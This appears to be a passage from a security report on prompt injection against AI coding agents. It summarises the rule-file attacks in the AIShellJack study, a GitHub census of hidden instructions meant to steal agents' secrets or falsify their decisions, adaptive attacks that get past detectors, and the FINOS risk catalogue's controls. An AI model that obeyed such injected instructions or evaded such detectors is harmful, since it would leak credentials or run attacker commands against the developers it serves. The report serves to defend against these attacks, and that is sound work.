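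How much usefulness the split sacrifices depends on the task. A sorting agent loses very little, because it mostly produces labels. A reviewing agent has to write free text, so the second job can check where a comment goes and how long it is, but not whether it is right. The split would protect the project's credentials but would not prevent a misleading review, and a person would still have to decide whether to merge. Isbarov and colleagues did not test this design, so their figures are only a rough guide to how much usefulness it would lose. The only task that failed under restricted tools was the one that needed to run commands.

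Agents that fix bugs lose the most capability. The reading job can prepare a change and run tests that need no login, but not tests against a database that holds real data. A team can give it an empty test database or delay those tests until a maintainer has read the proposed code. Delaying them slows the agent, because it would learn of a failed test only after the maintainer's review, and each new attempt would need another review.

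## How often injected instructions work, and how often they are found

A project's risk from prompt injection depends on how often someone plants instructions where an agent will read them and how often the agent follows them. In a 2025 laboratory experiment, coding assistants followed up to 84% of the instructions researchers planted. A 2026 count of real GitHub content found one attack in about 3.3 million items. These figures are compatible because the first measures how often planted instructions worked, and the second measures how often attacks were found among all the items counted.

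### Instructions planted in coding rule files

A coding rule file tells an assistant how to write code for a project, such as how to name files or which libraries to use. Developers share these files online, and one collection has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer downloads a rule file that an attacker has altered.

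Their program, AIShellJack, ran each test as follows:

1. It added a malicious instruction to a real rule file.
2. It opened a matching open-source project in the coding assistant, together with the altered file.
3. It asked the assistant to reorganise the code according to the rules, which is an ordinary request.
4. It recorded the commands that the assistant ran and compared them with the one the attacker wanted.

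The researchers adapted 314 instructions from a public library that security teams use to test their own defences. In mid-2025 they tried them on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and on GitHub Copilot. They tested Cursor's automatic mode, in which Cursor chooses the model, with all 314 instructions in each of five projects. In one of those projects, they also tested both tools with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each of the 2,826 tests once and let the assistants run commands without approval.

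| Tool and model | Projects | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 5 | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 41.1% |

Both models followed the attacker less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the program around the model makes a difference.

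The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. The next table gives averages for Cursor's automatic mode across the five projects. Some instructions count in more than one row.

| Purpose of the instruction | Number of instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a first foothold | 3 | 93.3% |
| Explore the machine and its files | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damage or disrupt the system | 20 | 83.0% |
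| Communicate with an attacker's server | 17 | 80.0% |
| Gather data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Run programs | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gain higher privileges | 38 | 71.5% |
| Obtain credentials | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoid detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

The highest and lowest rates come from very few instructions. The figure for credentials is more reliable: Cursor complied with about two in three attempts to obtain them.

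An attack counted as successful even if the assistant ran only part of the intended command. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that AIShellJack had classified 99.1% correctly, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share held for the highest success rate, 84%, about 75% of those attacks would have fully succeeded. AIShellJack also did not subtract actions the assistant would have taken with a clean rule file. This could inflate the success rate for attacks that explore the machine, since any agent lists and searches files before it reorganises code.

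The attacker's wording affected success much more than the developer's, which hardly mattered. Of 20 of the data-gathering instructions, between 15 and 19 succeeded depending on which of five requests the developer made, and between 0 and 19 succeeded depending on which of five ways the attacker presented them. The headline rates therefore apply to one presentation that worked well.

Blocking the assistant from running commands may not stop these attacks. Another 314 tests used planted text with instructions to write harmful commands into the project's source code, and Cursor did so in 277 of them (88%). Those commands would run when the developer next started the program. A developer can reduce this risk by reading downloaded rule files before using them and by running the resulting code in a sandbox without real credentials.

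A later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repeats the range of 41% to 84% and lists security flaws that let attackers bypass approval prompts and command allowlists. The success rates are now out of date because vendors have replaced the models and tool versions that the researchers tested.

### Results for newer models

Anthropic's system cards, which report tests of its models, include results for prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker changes the text after seeing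 what fails, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

The 0.41% figure could be either the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded. The second would mean far stronger protection. Under the first, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

Results for an earlier model show how much the setting and repeated attempts can matter. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to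 reach 79%, so some attacks must have been much more likely to succeed than others.

Anthropic also reports, partly on the basis of a new benchmark, that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. But an expert who studies one product can succeed much more often than these averages suggest. Security researcher Johann Rehberger says an attack he found on Claude Code's auto mode with Opus 5 works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

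All these figures are for Claude. A replay of real attacks, described below, provides some evidence on OpenAI's models. GitInject found that Google's Gemini CLI followed the instructions in both planted configuration files, even with the newest model tested. Heaton describes an October 2026 test of Copilot's command-line tool in which the attack's success depended on the model.

### A census of hidden instructions on GitHub

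In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, published in November 2026, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware measured how often people attempt prompt injection on GitHub, which laboratory tests can't show. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to include comments and go back to August 2025. They also searched the READMEs, or introductory pages, of the two million repositories with the most stars.

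A trial search for 3,721 suspicious phrases produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, often because people on GitHub were discussing prompt injection or reporting vulnerabilities. Nakibly and Babo therefore looked for text that an agent receives but GitHub does not display. They searched issues, pull requests and comments for hidden comments, which are notes that are in the raw text but do not appear on the page.

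| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collect issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, apart from routine notes left by software | 4,902,477 |
| Screen them with a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Check the result with a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Remove text that comes only from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Review every remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

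The template check was necessary because GitHub copies a project's template, including its hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request. Without the check, the researchers would have attributed 60% of the stronger model's findings to people who had only filled in the template.

Manual review changed the result even more. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The reviewers found another 11 attacks that the model had put in a different category. Relying on the model's labels alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

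Some of the reviewers' decisions required judgement. They excluded 11 harmless probes that were recognisable as security tests, but counted six attacks that sent data to services popular with security researchers, because a criminal could use the same services. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, but the paper does not report how often the two reviewers agreed.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
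|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Influence what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restrict or expose agents | 345 | A template tells agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | An outsider tells an issue-sorting agent to disclose its secrets |

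The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal an agent's secrets, and eight were attempts to falsify its decision, for example to get an issue past a security check. The other 16 were attempts to make the agent do some other job for the attacker. One account posted 11 of those 16 in its own repositories, asking any agent working there to promote the account's projects.

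Attackers seem to choose their targets. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read how the project had set up the agent.

The researchers searched the READMEs of two million repositories and found hidden text for AI agents in 107. Four of those contained attacks, or one in every 500,000 repositories searched. This rate is higher than in issues, pull requests and comments, although two of the four were renamed copies of the other two. A further search of 250,000 newly created repositories found no attacks. Maintainers have little reason to plant an attack in their own README, since it would target their own users.

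In November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues can still read the instruction. Maintainers who find an injected instruction should delete it as well as close the issue.

### Projects that send hidden messages to their own agents

Two thirds of the findings came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, several agents work through the same list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a comment hidden from human readers, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent that posted first takes the issue. This lets the agents coordinate without a separate system.

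These messages are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment could copy the format of an earlier one and post a fake. GitHub records who wrote each comment, but an agent that acts on the text without checking the author would treat a stranger's message as one from the project. A false approval could do more harm than a false claim, which might only delay some work. Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages in ten projects that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check.

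They did not test whether those projects' agents check the author, and found no attack that copied a format a project uses. But this use of hidden text grew from 1.9 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September. Attacks showed no clear trend over the same months.

The software that reads the messages could prevent the imitation by accepting only those written by the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, the researchers recommend a visible label or status that only maintainers can set.

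### Replaying the real attacks

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 attacks could have worked. They gave each one to five models, along with a short description of the targeted agent's job. The models could ask to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools were fake, so these requests had no effect. Each model also received every item with the hidden comments removed, a comparison that AIShellJack lacked. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the attacker's action with the hidden text present and not without it.

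GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. The other four, GPT-5.6 Terra and the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, carried out none.

Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted issue-sorting agents. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to falsify a decision, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Maintainers may want to use a small model to sort issues, because the agent runs on every new issue and the cost adds up. If they do, the model's answer should not be enough on its own to pass a security check.

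Some of the resistance came from models returning no answer, which blocks the attack but also leaves the issue unsorted. Claude Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet returned none to 16. Opus still refused six items and Sonnet four after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so something in the visible part must have triggered those refusals.

Each model was tested only once on each attack. Four models never complied in 43 attempts each, but that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also wrote their own instructions for the agents, and the real projects' instructions may offer more or less protection.

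No attack succeeded once the hidden comments were removed. This was almost certain, because the census covered only hidden text, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The result supports filtering as a defence against hidden instructions but provides no evidence about visible ones.

### Why the success rates differ

An attacker who puts in more effort can succeed several times as often. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested rule files that told an agent to replace a well-known software package with the attacker's, using five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best hand-written attack succeeded 15% of the time on average. A program that repeatedly rewrote the instruction and tested the results raised this to 79%. The program could test its instructions on the same agent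 and model as the target, which many real attackers can't do.

| Result | What it is a share of | Models | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: 41% to 84% | Instructions planted in rule files | Commercial models from 2025 | Fixed wording |
| Wang and colleagues: 79% | Coding tasks with an altered rule file | Five open-weight models | Wording improved by repeated testing |
| Digital Applied: 0.41% | Attacks on coding scenarios | Claude Mythos 5 | Adapts to failures |
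| Nakibly and Babo's replay: 19% | Real attacks found on GitHub | GPT-5.6 Luna | Original text, one attempt |
| Nakibly and Babo's census: 0.00003% | All items collected from GitHub | None | Whoever posted the text |

The success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Mythos 5 is far lower than Luna's 19%, even though an attacker who adapts should do better than one who doesn't. The difference in models probably explains much of this gap, though the tasks also differed. Where the injected text appears matters too. GitInject found that agents tend to follow instructions in planted files more readily than those in issue text.

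A project can estimate its risk by combining the number of attacks it expects with the chance that each one works. At the census's average rate, an agent that reads 10,000 items a year has about a 0.3% chance of meeting at least one hidden attack in that year.

This average is misleading for a prominent project. The repository for Google's Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks. If an agent had an independent 19% chance of obeying each of four attacks, there would be a 57% chance that at least one succeeded. This is only an illustration, not an estimate for Gemini CLI, because the 19% comes from another company's model. A well-known project should plan for attacks. For a small project, the damage a successful attack could do matters more than the average rate.

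### What the census cannot see

The count of 43 is a minimum, because the census could not cover several kinds of text:

- **Visible instructions.** The attack on Claude Code Security Review used a pull request title, which anyone could read, so the census would not have counted it. An attacker has less need to hide the text if the agent responds within seconds, before a maintainer has looked.
- **Private repositories.** Fewer outsiders can write there, but an employee, a contractor or a stolen account could plant instructions.
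- **Other files.** The researchers did not search source code, the messages that describe commits, or agents' instruction files. This excludes the rule files that AIShellJack used.
- **Most comments.** The complete collection from June to September contained no comments. GH Archive does include them, but by August 2026 it held only about 2% of the number of issues in the researchers' own collection.
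- **Text that the models missed.** Reviewers could discard false alarms, but they never saw the items that the two models had rejected. The researchers did not estimate how many attacks were lost this way.

The search of issues, pull requests and comments also covered only one way of hiding text, but this probably made little difference. In READMEs, where the researchers looked for four ways, hidden comments accounted for 105 of the 107 repositories with findings.

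The census also does not show how many attacks succeeded on GitHub. The researchers had no access to the targeted agents' logs, which would be the best place to look. A project named in the census could check its own logs to see what its agent did after each attack appeared.

### How well defences hold up

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) reviews 78 studies and includes no new tests. According to its abstract, most of 18 defences stopped fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks, but the body of the paper refers to 12 defences.

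Their most specific evidence comes from another team's tests of six detectors, programs that try to recognise injected text. Earlier results had suggested that fewer than 12% of attacks would get past any of them, but between 78% and 93% of attacks adapted to the detectors got through. This is good reason to distrust high scores against a fixed set of attacks, but it is weaker evidence about defences that don't try to recognise injected text.

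The review should be used with care because it gives AIShellJack's success rate for sending data out as 84%. The actual rate was 55.6%, and 84% was the highest rate for any of the five projects.

Detection is also harder because attacks are rare. If one item in 3.3 million contains an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items will raise about 33,000 false alarms for every real attack, too many for anyone to investigate. A detector can still be useful if the project keeps flagged issues away from the agent and lets a maintainer sort them, since the maintainer then has to sort only one issue in a hundred by hand.

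Maloyan and Namiot are more hopeful about designs that limit what an agent can do after reading hostile text. One of these, CaMeL, isolates the agent's capabilities and, according to the review, offers provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simpler approach, which adds a page or two of security rules to the instructions the agent receives at the start of a session. A language model writes the rules in advance, based on known attacks or on recorded cases in which an agent complied with a harmful request. The researchers tested the rules on six models with RedCode, a collection of harmful requests for coding agents.

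| Protection | Harmful tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| SkillShield, one set of rules for every threat | 43.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests | 42.7% |
| SkillShield, rules for a group of related threats | 36.2% |
| SkillShield, rules for one known type of threat | 14.5% |

These SkillShield figures are for rules based on known attacks. The general rules also reduced the average severity of the malware the models wrote, from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. But to get the best result for harmful tasks, the operator has to know which type of threat the agent will face. A general coding agent could face any of them, and each set of rules has to fit within 10,000 characters, so rules that cover every threat contain less detail about each.

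SkillShield may also have made at least one model less capable. With a general set of rules based on recorded failures, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests but failed to complete 92.5% of them. If the rules also make it fail at legitimate work, the protection is less valuable than it appears. Rules based on known attacks led agents to refuse an average of only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks, but the researchers did not test whether the agents could still complete those tasks.

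The results don't show how well SkillShield would stop prompt injection. In RedCode, the harmful request comes directly from the user, and Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about instructions hidden in a project's files. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the rules. When they put the harmful requests into a fictional setting, agents given the general rules based on recorded failures carried out 47.8% of them, compared with 43.2% for agents with Llama Guard 3. SkillShield is practical to add to other controls, but the agent's permissions still have to limit the damage when the model doesn't follow the rules.

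Removing hidden comments before an agent reads an issue has a more predictable effect, because conventional software can do it without judging what the text means. According to Nakibly and Babo, GitHub does this for its Copilot cloud agent. Guan's attack on Copilot used text that a human reader couldn't see, so either GitHub added the filter later or the filter missed that text.

A filter that removes every hidden comment would also break some projects' own systems. Their agents could no longer coordinate through hidden messages, and contributors' agents would not see the notices marking which parts of a form a person should fill in. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. The filter would also have to recognise and keep hidden notes from the project's templates, because GitHub copies them into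 outsiders' pull requests.

Visible instructions would still reach the agent, so a filter does not replace limits on what the agent can access and change.

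## The FINOS risk catalogue and the controls it lists

A risk catalogue is a structured list of risks, each with its causes, consequences and controls, which are measures against the risk. Preventive controls act before a failure, detective controls during it and corrective controls afterwards. A company about to introduce coding agents can use a published catalogue to look for problems others have had, such as Cline's stolen token or Samsung's pasted source code.

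FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) is a catalogue of risks and controls for banks and other financial companies. Members of FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, write the entries. In *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, Eberhardt (2025) counted 34 risks and controls in the first version, which came out that June. Version 2 followed in November with entries on agents, and Eberhardt urged companies experimenting with agents to adopt it.

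Version 3 of the catalogue, dated 26 October 2026, lists 24 risks: 11 operational, 10 security and 3 regulatory. FINOS calls the controls mitigations and sorts them into preventive and detective groups. There is no corrective group, so a corrective measure such as revoking a stolen password appears within a preventive control.

### How an entry is built

The entry on credential theft through agents, FINOS's *Agent-Mediated Credential Discovery and Harvesting*, shows the format. Its identifier, AIR-SEC-029, consists of the prefix AIR, the type of risk (SEC for security) and a number. The entry has these parts:

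- a summary of the risk
- a longer description of how an attacker could make an agent search for credentials
- scenarios from finance, such as an agent that extracts the logins for a payment system
- consequences
- risk factors, such as storing credentials in configuration files or environment variables

The format has no field for an owner, a likelihood or an early warning sign. Google's catalogue goes slightly further and lists, for each control, whether companies that create models or companies that use them can implement it. A bank that copies an entry from either catalogue into its own records still has to name a responsible person.

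FINOS stores each risk and each control in a separate text file. According to *Conventions for the Jekyll Project*, its guide for contributors, the file for a control lists the risks it mitigates, but the file for a risk lists no controls. The website software adds the reverse links, so contributors have to record each link only once. However, someone who adds a new risk must also edit the file of every relevant control, or the risk will appear on the website with no controls listed.

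*Seven risk documents have lost their related_risks relationships to a missing newline*, a bug report on the project, describes a July 2026 change that left out a line break in seven risk files. As a result, the website software ignored their links to related risks. The files still loaded normally, so nobody noticed the mistake until someone ran a checking program. The report gives the total as 20 lost links, but its table lists only 19.

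### The three entries and their controls

"Information Leaked To Hosted Model" (AIR-RC-001) covers data a company sends to an outside provider. The provider may store the data insecurely, or the model may memorise it and reveal it to another user. FINOS notes that business services usually protect data better than free ones, which often train on what users enter. The entry focuses much more on what happens once the provider has the data than on why an employee sent it.

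"Prompt Injection" (AIR-SEC-010) covers direct and indirect injection. FINOS treats jailbreaking as direct injection, so a bank that counts its incidents under this entry would count attacks by its users together with attacks on its users. A separate entry covers injections that change which tools an agent uses or how it uses them. The attacks on Cline's and Anthropic's agents would fit under either entry.

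The credential entry begins with agents that someone has "manipulated or exploited". This fits Guan's attacks on three coding agents, but not the agent that listed every environment variable during a routine code review, with no attacker involved. FINOS's new entry on agent skills also emphasizes compromised or malicious skills, yet most of the leaking skills that Chen and colleagues found were carelessly written rather than malicious. A team that reads these entries literally could guard against attackers but overlook leaks from its own debugging code.

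The table matches FINOS's controls to the three risks by their stated purposes.

| Risk | Preventive controls | Detective controls |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaked to a hosted model | Classify data by sensitivity; filter it before it reaches an outside service; agree in the contract how the provider may store and use prompts | Data leakage prevention and detection |
| Prompt injection | AI firewall; filters between users, applications and models | Audit of agents' decisions |
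| Credential discovery by agents | Credential protection framework | Audit of agents' decisions |

FINOS also groups these three risks with five others under a supervisory heading on cybersecurity and data protection. It lists eight controls for the group, which do not include data classification.

The most detailed control is FINOS's *Agentic System Credential Protection Framework*, which contains 60 measures, including vaults, short-lived tokens and monitoring for unusual access. One measure, keeping agents away from environment variables that may contain credentials, would have prevented the exposure during the code review. Another is to rotate all related credentials after a compromise, as Grafana Labs eventually did. But the framework does not include testing that a revoked credential no longer works, which would have exposed Cline's mistake.

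FINOS's guidance on prompt injection focuses largely on filtering. *AI Firewall Implementation and Management* describes software that inspects and filters what enters and leaves a model. FINOS acknowledges that fixed filters miss subtle injections and that written instructions to the model are not a robust control. It suggests using a second model as a judge, but attackers can adapt to that too.

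Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, advised companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts" in OWASP's September 2026 announcement of its updated list of AI risks. GitInject supports his advice, since restricting who could start an agent stopped every attack in the set.

An audit log detailed enough to explain an agent's action may also contain a password the agent read, so FINOS offers four levels of logging. The lowest keeps no prompts or reasoning, and FINOS recommends it for work such as software development with code review, where a leak could do more harm than the missing records. The next level records enough data and tool calls to reproduce what happened. An agent that reads issues filed by strangers probably needs at least this level, with credentials removed from the log. FINOS asks companies to write down which level they chose and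 why.

### No entry for misjudged data

FINOS's 24 risks do not include people or tools misjudging how sensitive data is. The catalogue lists data classification only as a control. An older version of FINOS's *Data Quality & Classification/Sensitivity* links classification to information leaked to a hosted model and to unauthorised access. The entry on intellectual property mentions employees entering trade secrets into public AI tools.

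OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, spreads the problem over other entries too. OWASP (2026) updated its ten risks for applications built on language models in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, they are:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than it should
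4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Samsung's leaks would fall under sensitive information disclosure, which covers the result but not the misjudgement behind it. OWASP's separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, has entries such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges, but none on data classification. The US standards institute NIST lists twelve risks in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), and the closest to data classification are data privacy and information security.

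Google's catalogue uses the Samsung leak as an example and lists "user data management" as the control. The nearest thing to a separate entry is in PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI risks. It includes information leakage "due to improper usage", taken from a Chinese standards committee's 2024 list, and classifies it as human and unintentional.

Without an entry for misjudged sensitivity, a company may apply the wrong remedy. If it files Samsung's leaks under "Information Leaked To Hosted Model", it will find advice on contracts, encryption and the provider's storage. Those measures limit the harm after an upload, but they don't help an engineer recognise that a program is confidential. Bryant's *Foundational considerations in mitigating AI data risk* traces many AI data risks to companies' limited understanding of how valuable and sensitive their data is.

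Dividing the work between departments can also leave some of it unassigned. The legal team negotiates the provider's terms and the security team runs the DLP software, but neither necessarily checks whether developers can classify a log correctly. Microsoft observes that responsibility for data governance is often fragmented and recommends naming data owners within business units.

In its sister catalogue for systems made up of several agents, FINOS requires a sensitivity label on every data source that feeds the system's knowledge store or that a company uses to fine-tune a model. This requirement doesn't cover a log that a developer pastes into a chat. The same catalogue lists a threat called *Hosted-provider data-handling exposure*, which concerns data that passes through the company's own gateway to the model. An employee who uses a personal account bypasses that gateway.

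A short entry for misjudged data sensitivity seems justified, because it has its own warning signs, controls and natural owner, and it contributes to several of the listed risks. FINOS could reasonably answer that misjudgement is a cause rather than a risk, and that an entry for every cause would make the catalogue unusable. At a minimum, FINOS could list misjudgement among the causes of information leaked to a hosted model.

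### Three model entries

The entries below add the fields that FINOS leaves out. Each describes one concrete scenario, because a category like "credential theft" is too broad to assign or test.

| Field | Leaked credential | Misjudged data | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An agent reads a live database password while repairing a test and commits it to a public repository | A developer pastes a production log with customer records into a personal AI account | A stranger's issue makes an issue-sorting agent publish a key |
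| Cause | The agent can read a live password that it doesn't need | The developer doesn't know the log's level or the account's terms | One job reads strangers' text, holds a key and can publish |
| Early sign | Passwords appear in session transcripts or tool settings | Developers disagree about where the same file may go | The agent attempts an action that sorting doesn't require |
| Owner | The team that runs the database | The named owner of the customer data | The maintainer of the CI pipeline |
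| What remains | Someone may use the password before the team revokes it | Nobody can revoke a customer's address | The agent may still apply a wrong label or post a misleading comment |

The next table lists the controls and the support for each. "Measurement" means someone tested the control or measured its effect. "Incidents" means a documented failure occurred where the control was missing or did not work. "Expert judgement" means the control is plausible but has neither kind of support.

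| Control | Type | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaked credential** | | |
| Give the agent only a test database's password | Preventive | Incidents: an agent listed live production passwords |
| Add credentials to requests through a vault | Preventive | Measurement: 16 checks by one vault's makers |
| Keep tool settings out of git and published packages | Preventive | Incidents: Claude Code's settings files |
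| Block uploads that contain known kinds of key | Preventive | Measurement: GitHub roughly halved the rate for those kinds |
| Issue credentials that expire quickly | Preventive | Expert judgement |
| Scan code before each push | Detective | Measurement: one scanner found 37% of secrets in one test and over 90% in another |
| Plant decoy credentials and watch for their use | Detective | Measurement: Moore's decoys exposed three hacked providers |
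| Rotate the credential and test that the old one fails | Corrective | Incidents: Cline |
| **Misjudged data** | | |
| Give developers a short list of what may go where | Preventive | Expert judgement |
| Provide a company account with suitable terms | Preventive | Expert judgement |
| Block documents that carry a restricted marking | Preventive | Incidents: CISA, according to anonymous officials |
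| Warn people when they paste sensitive text | Preventive | Expert judgement, plus a vendor's success story without figures |
| Test labels and exclusions with a harmless file | Detective | Incidents: Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Ask the provider to delete the data and inform those affected | Corrective | Expert judgement |
| **Injected instruction** | | |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | Preventive | Measurement: none of nine attacks worked |
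| Restrict the agent's tools | Preventive | Measurement: five of nine attacks still worked |
| Remove hidden text written by outsiders | Preventive | Measurement: stopped hidden attacks in a replay |
| Separate reading from privileged action | Preventive | Expert judgement |
| Isolate release jobs from jobs that outsiders can influence | Preventive | Incidents: Cline and TanStack |
| Alert on actions that the task doesn't require | Detective | Expert judgement |
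| Delete the injected text and rotate every credential the job could reach | Corrective | Incidents: Grafana Labs, for the rotation |

No control against misjudged data has support from measurement, and no corrective control does either.

The type of support for a control doesn't show how strong the control is. A scanner with a measured detection rate of 37% misses most secrets, while a password to an empty test database is clearly of little use to a thief, even without an experiment to show it. The test password only helps if developers actually use it, which a company can check in its own configuration files.

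For some tasks, the risk may be too high even with every control in place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would include sorting public issues if the job had no access to anything valuable, but not repairing a live customer database.

### A scoring example

Companies often score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, then estimate both again with a control in place. FINOS provides no scores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance each year that an agent will leak a live database password, which would cost $500,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × $500,000, or $100,000 a year.

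The company considers two controls. A scan before each push would catch three quarters of the leaks, which lowers the likelihood. A test password would leave the likelihood unchanged but reduce the cost of a leak to $5,000. The last column shows the same estimates scored on five-point scales, the method Corvic's researchers used for their vault.

| Controls | Likelihood per year | Impact | Expected loss per year | Five-point score |
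|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Scan | 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Test password | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Both | 5% | $5,000 | $250 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The test password is better in both columns, but the five-point score understates its advantage. The score falls to a fifth of its original value, while the expected loss falls to a hundredth. Points on such a scale give a rough order, not equal steps, so multiplying them can hide large differences.

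The example also shows that the value of a control depends on which other controls are already in place. The scan saves $75,000 a year on its own but only $750 once the agent has a test password. The company may still want the scan for its other credentials.

### Where scores mislead

The likelihood of a risk can change after a company installs a control, because attackers adapt to it. Suppose the company also estimates a 20% chance of a successful prompt injection each year and installs a detector. In the tests that Maloyan and Namiot reviewed, fewer than 12% of a fixed set of attacks got past the detectors. Using 12%, the company would lower its estimate to 2.4%. But 78% to 93% of attacks that had been adapted to the detectors got through, which would put the likelihood at 16% to 19%.

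A test password holds up better, because rewording an injection doesn't give the password access to anything more valuable. For a control that depends on recognising an attack, the company should enter a range that includes the control's result against an attacker who adapts to it.

Scoring each entry separately also assumes that the risks are independent, which these three are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a successful injection, and a 10% chance that someone has misjudged a configuration file and left the live password where the agent can read it. Either event alone costs $5,000 to clean up, so each is recorded as a separate risk with an expected loss of $500.

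If both happen together, the attacker gets the customer database and the loss is $500,000. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide in 1% of years, and the expected loss would be $5,000. But a team that leaves an agent on risky default settings may also be careless with passwords. If the live password is exposed in half of the cases where an injection succeeds, the combined chance is 5% and the expected loss is $25,000, which is 25 times the total of the two separate entries.

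A company can avoid this error by scoring the whole path, from the stranger's issue through the exposed password to the customer records. This also better reflects the value of controls that reduce several risks. A test password reduces the harm from an accidental commit, a misjudged configuration file and an injection, but a table with one row per risk may count only one of those benefits.

### The case for and against catalogues

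One argument for catalogues is that they give people a shared language. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* found that existing documents each use their own jargon and have gaps. FINOS links its entries to the EU AI Act, NIST's guidance, OWASP's lists and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A developer, a lawyer and an auditor can then find the same risk under different names.

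These links go out of date quickly, though. The first version of FINOS's *Information Leaked to Hosted Model* cites OWASP's risk of sensitive information disclosure as LLM06, a later version cites it as LLM02:2025, and version 3 cites it as LLM02:2026. Version 3 also mixes OWASP's 2025 and 2026 numbers. Its entry on agents that exceed their permissions uses the 2026 numbers, in which LLM03 is excessive agency, but its entry on skills still uses the 2025 numbers, in which LLM03 is supply chain risks. A reader who leaves out the year could look up the wrong risk.

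The catalogue's contents can become outdated, as can its references. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) describes traditional risk frameworks as "structurally unequipped" for how fast companies are deploying agents. Ellison works for FINOS, which offers an alternative, but the criticism applies to any catalogue that people review once a year. FINOS has the advantage of working in public, so anyone can report errors such as the missing line breaks. Companies that copy the catalogue should record which version they used and check for changes after each serious incident.

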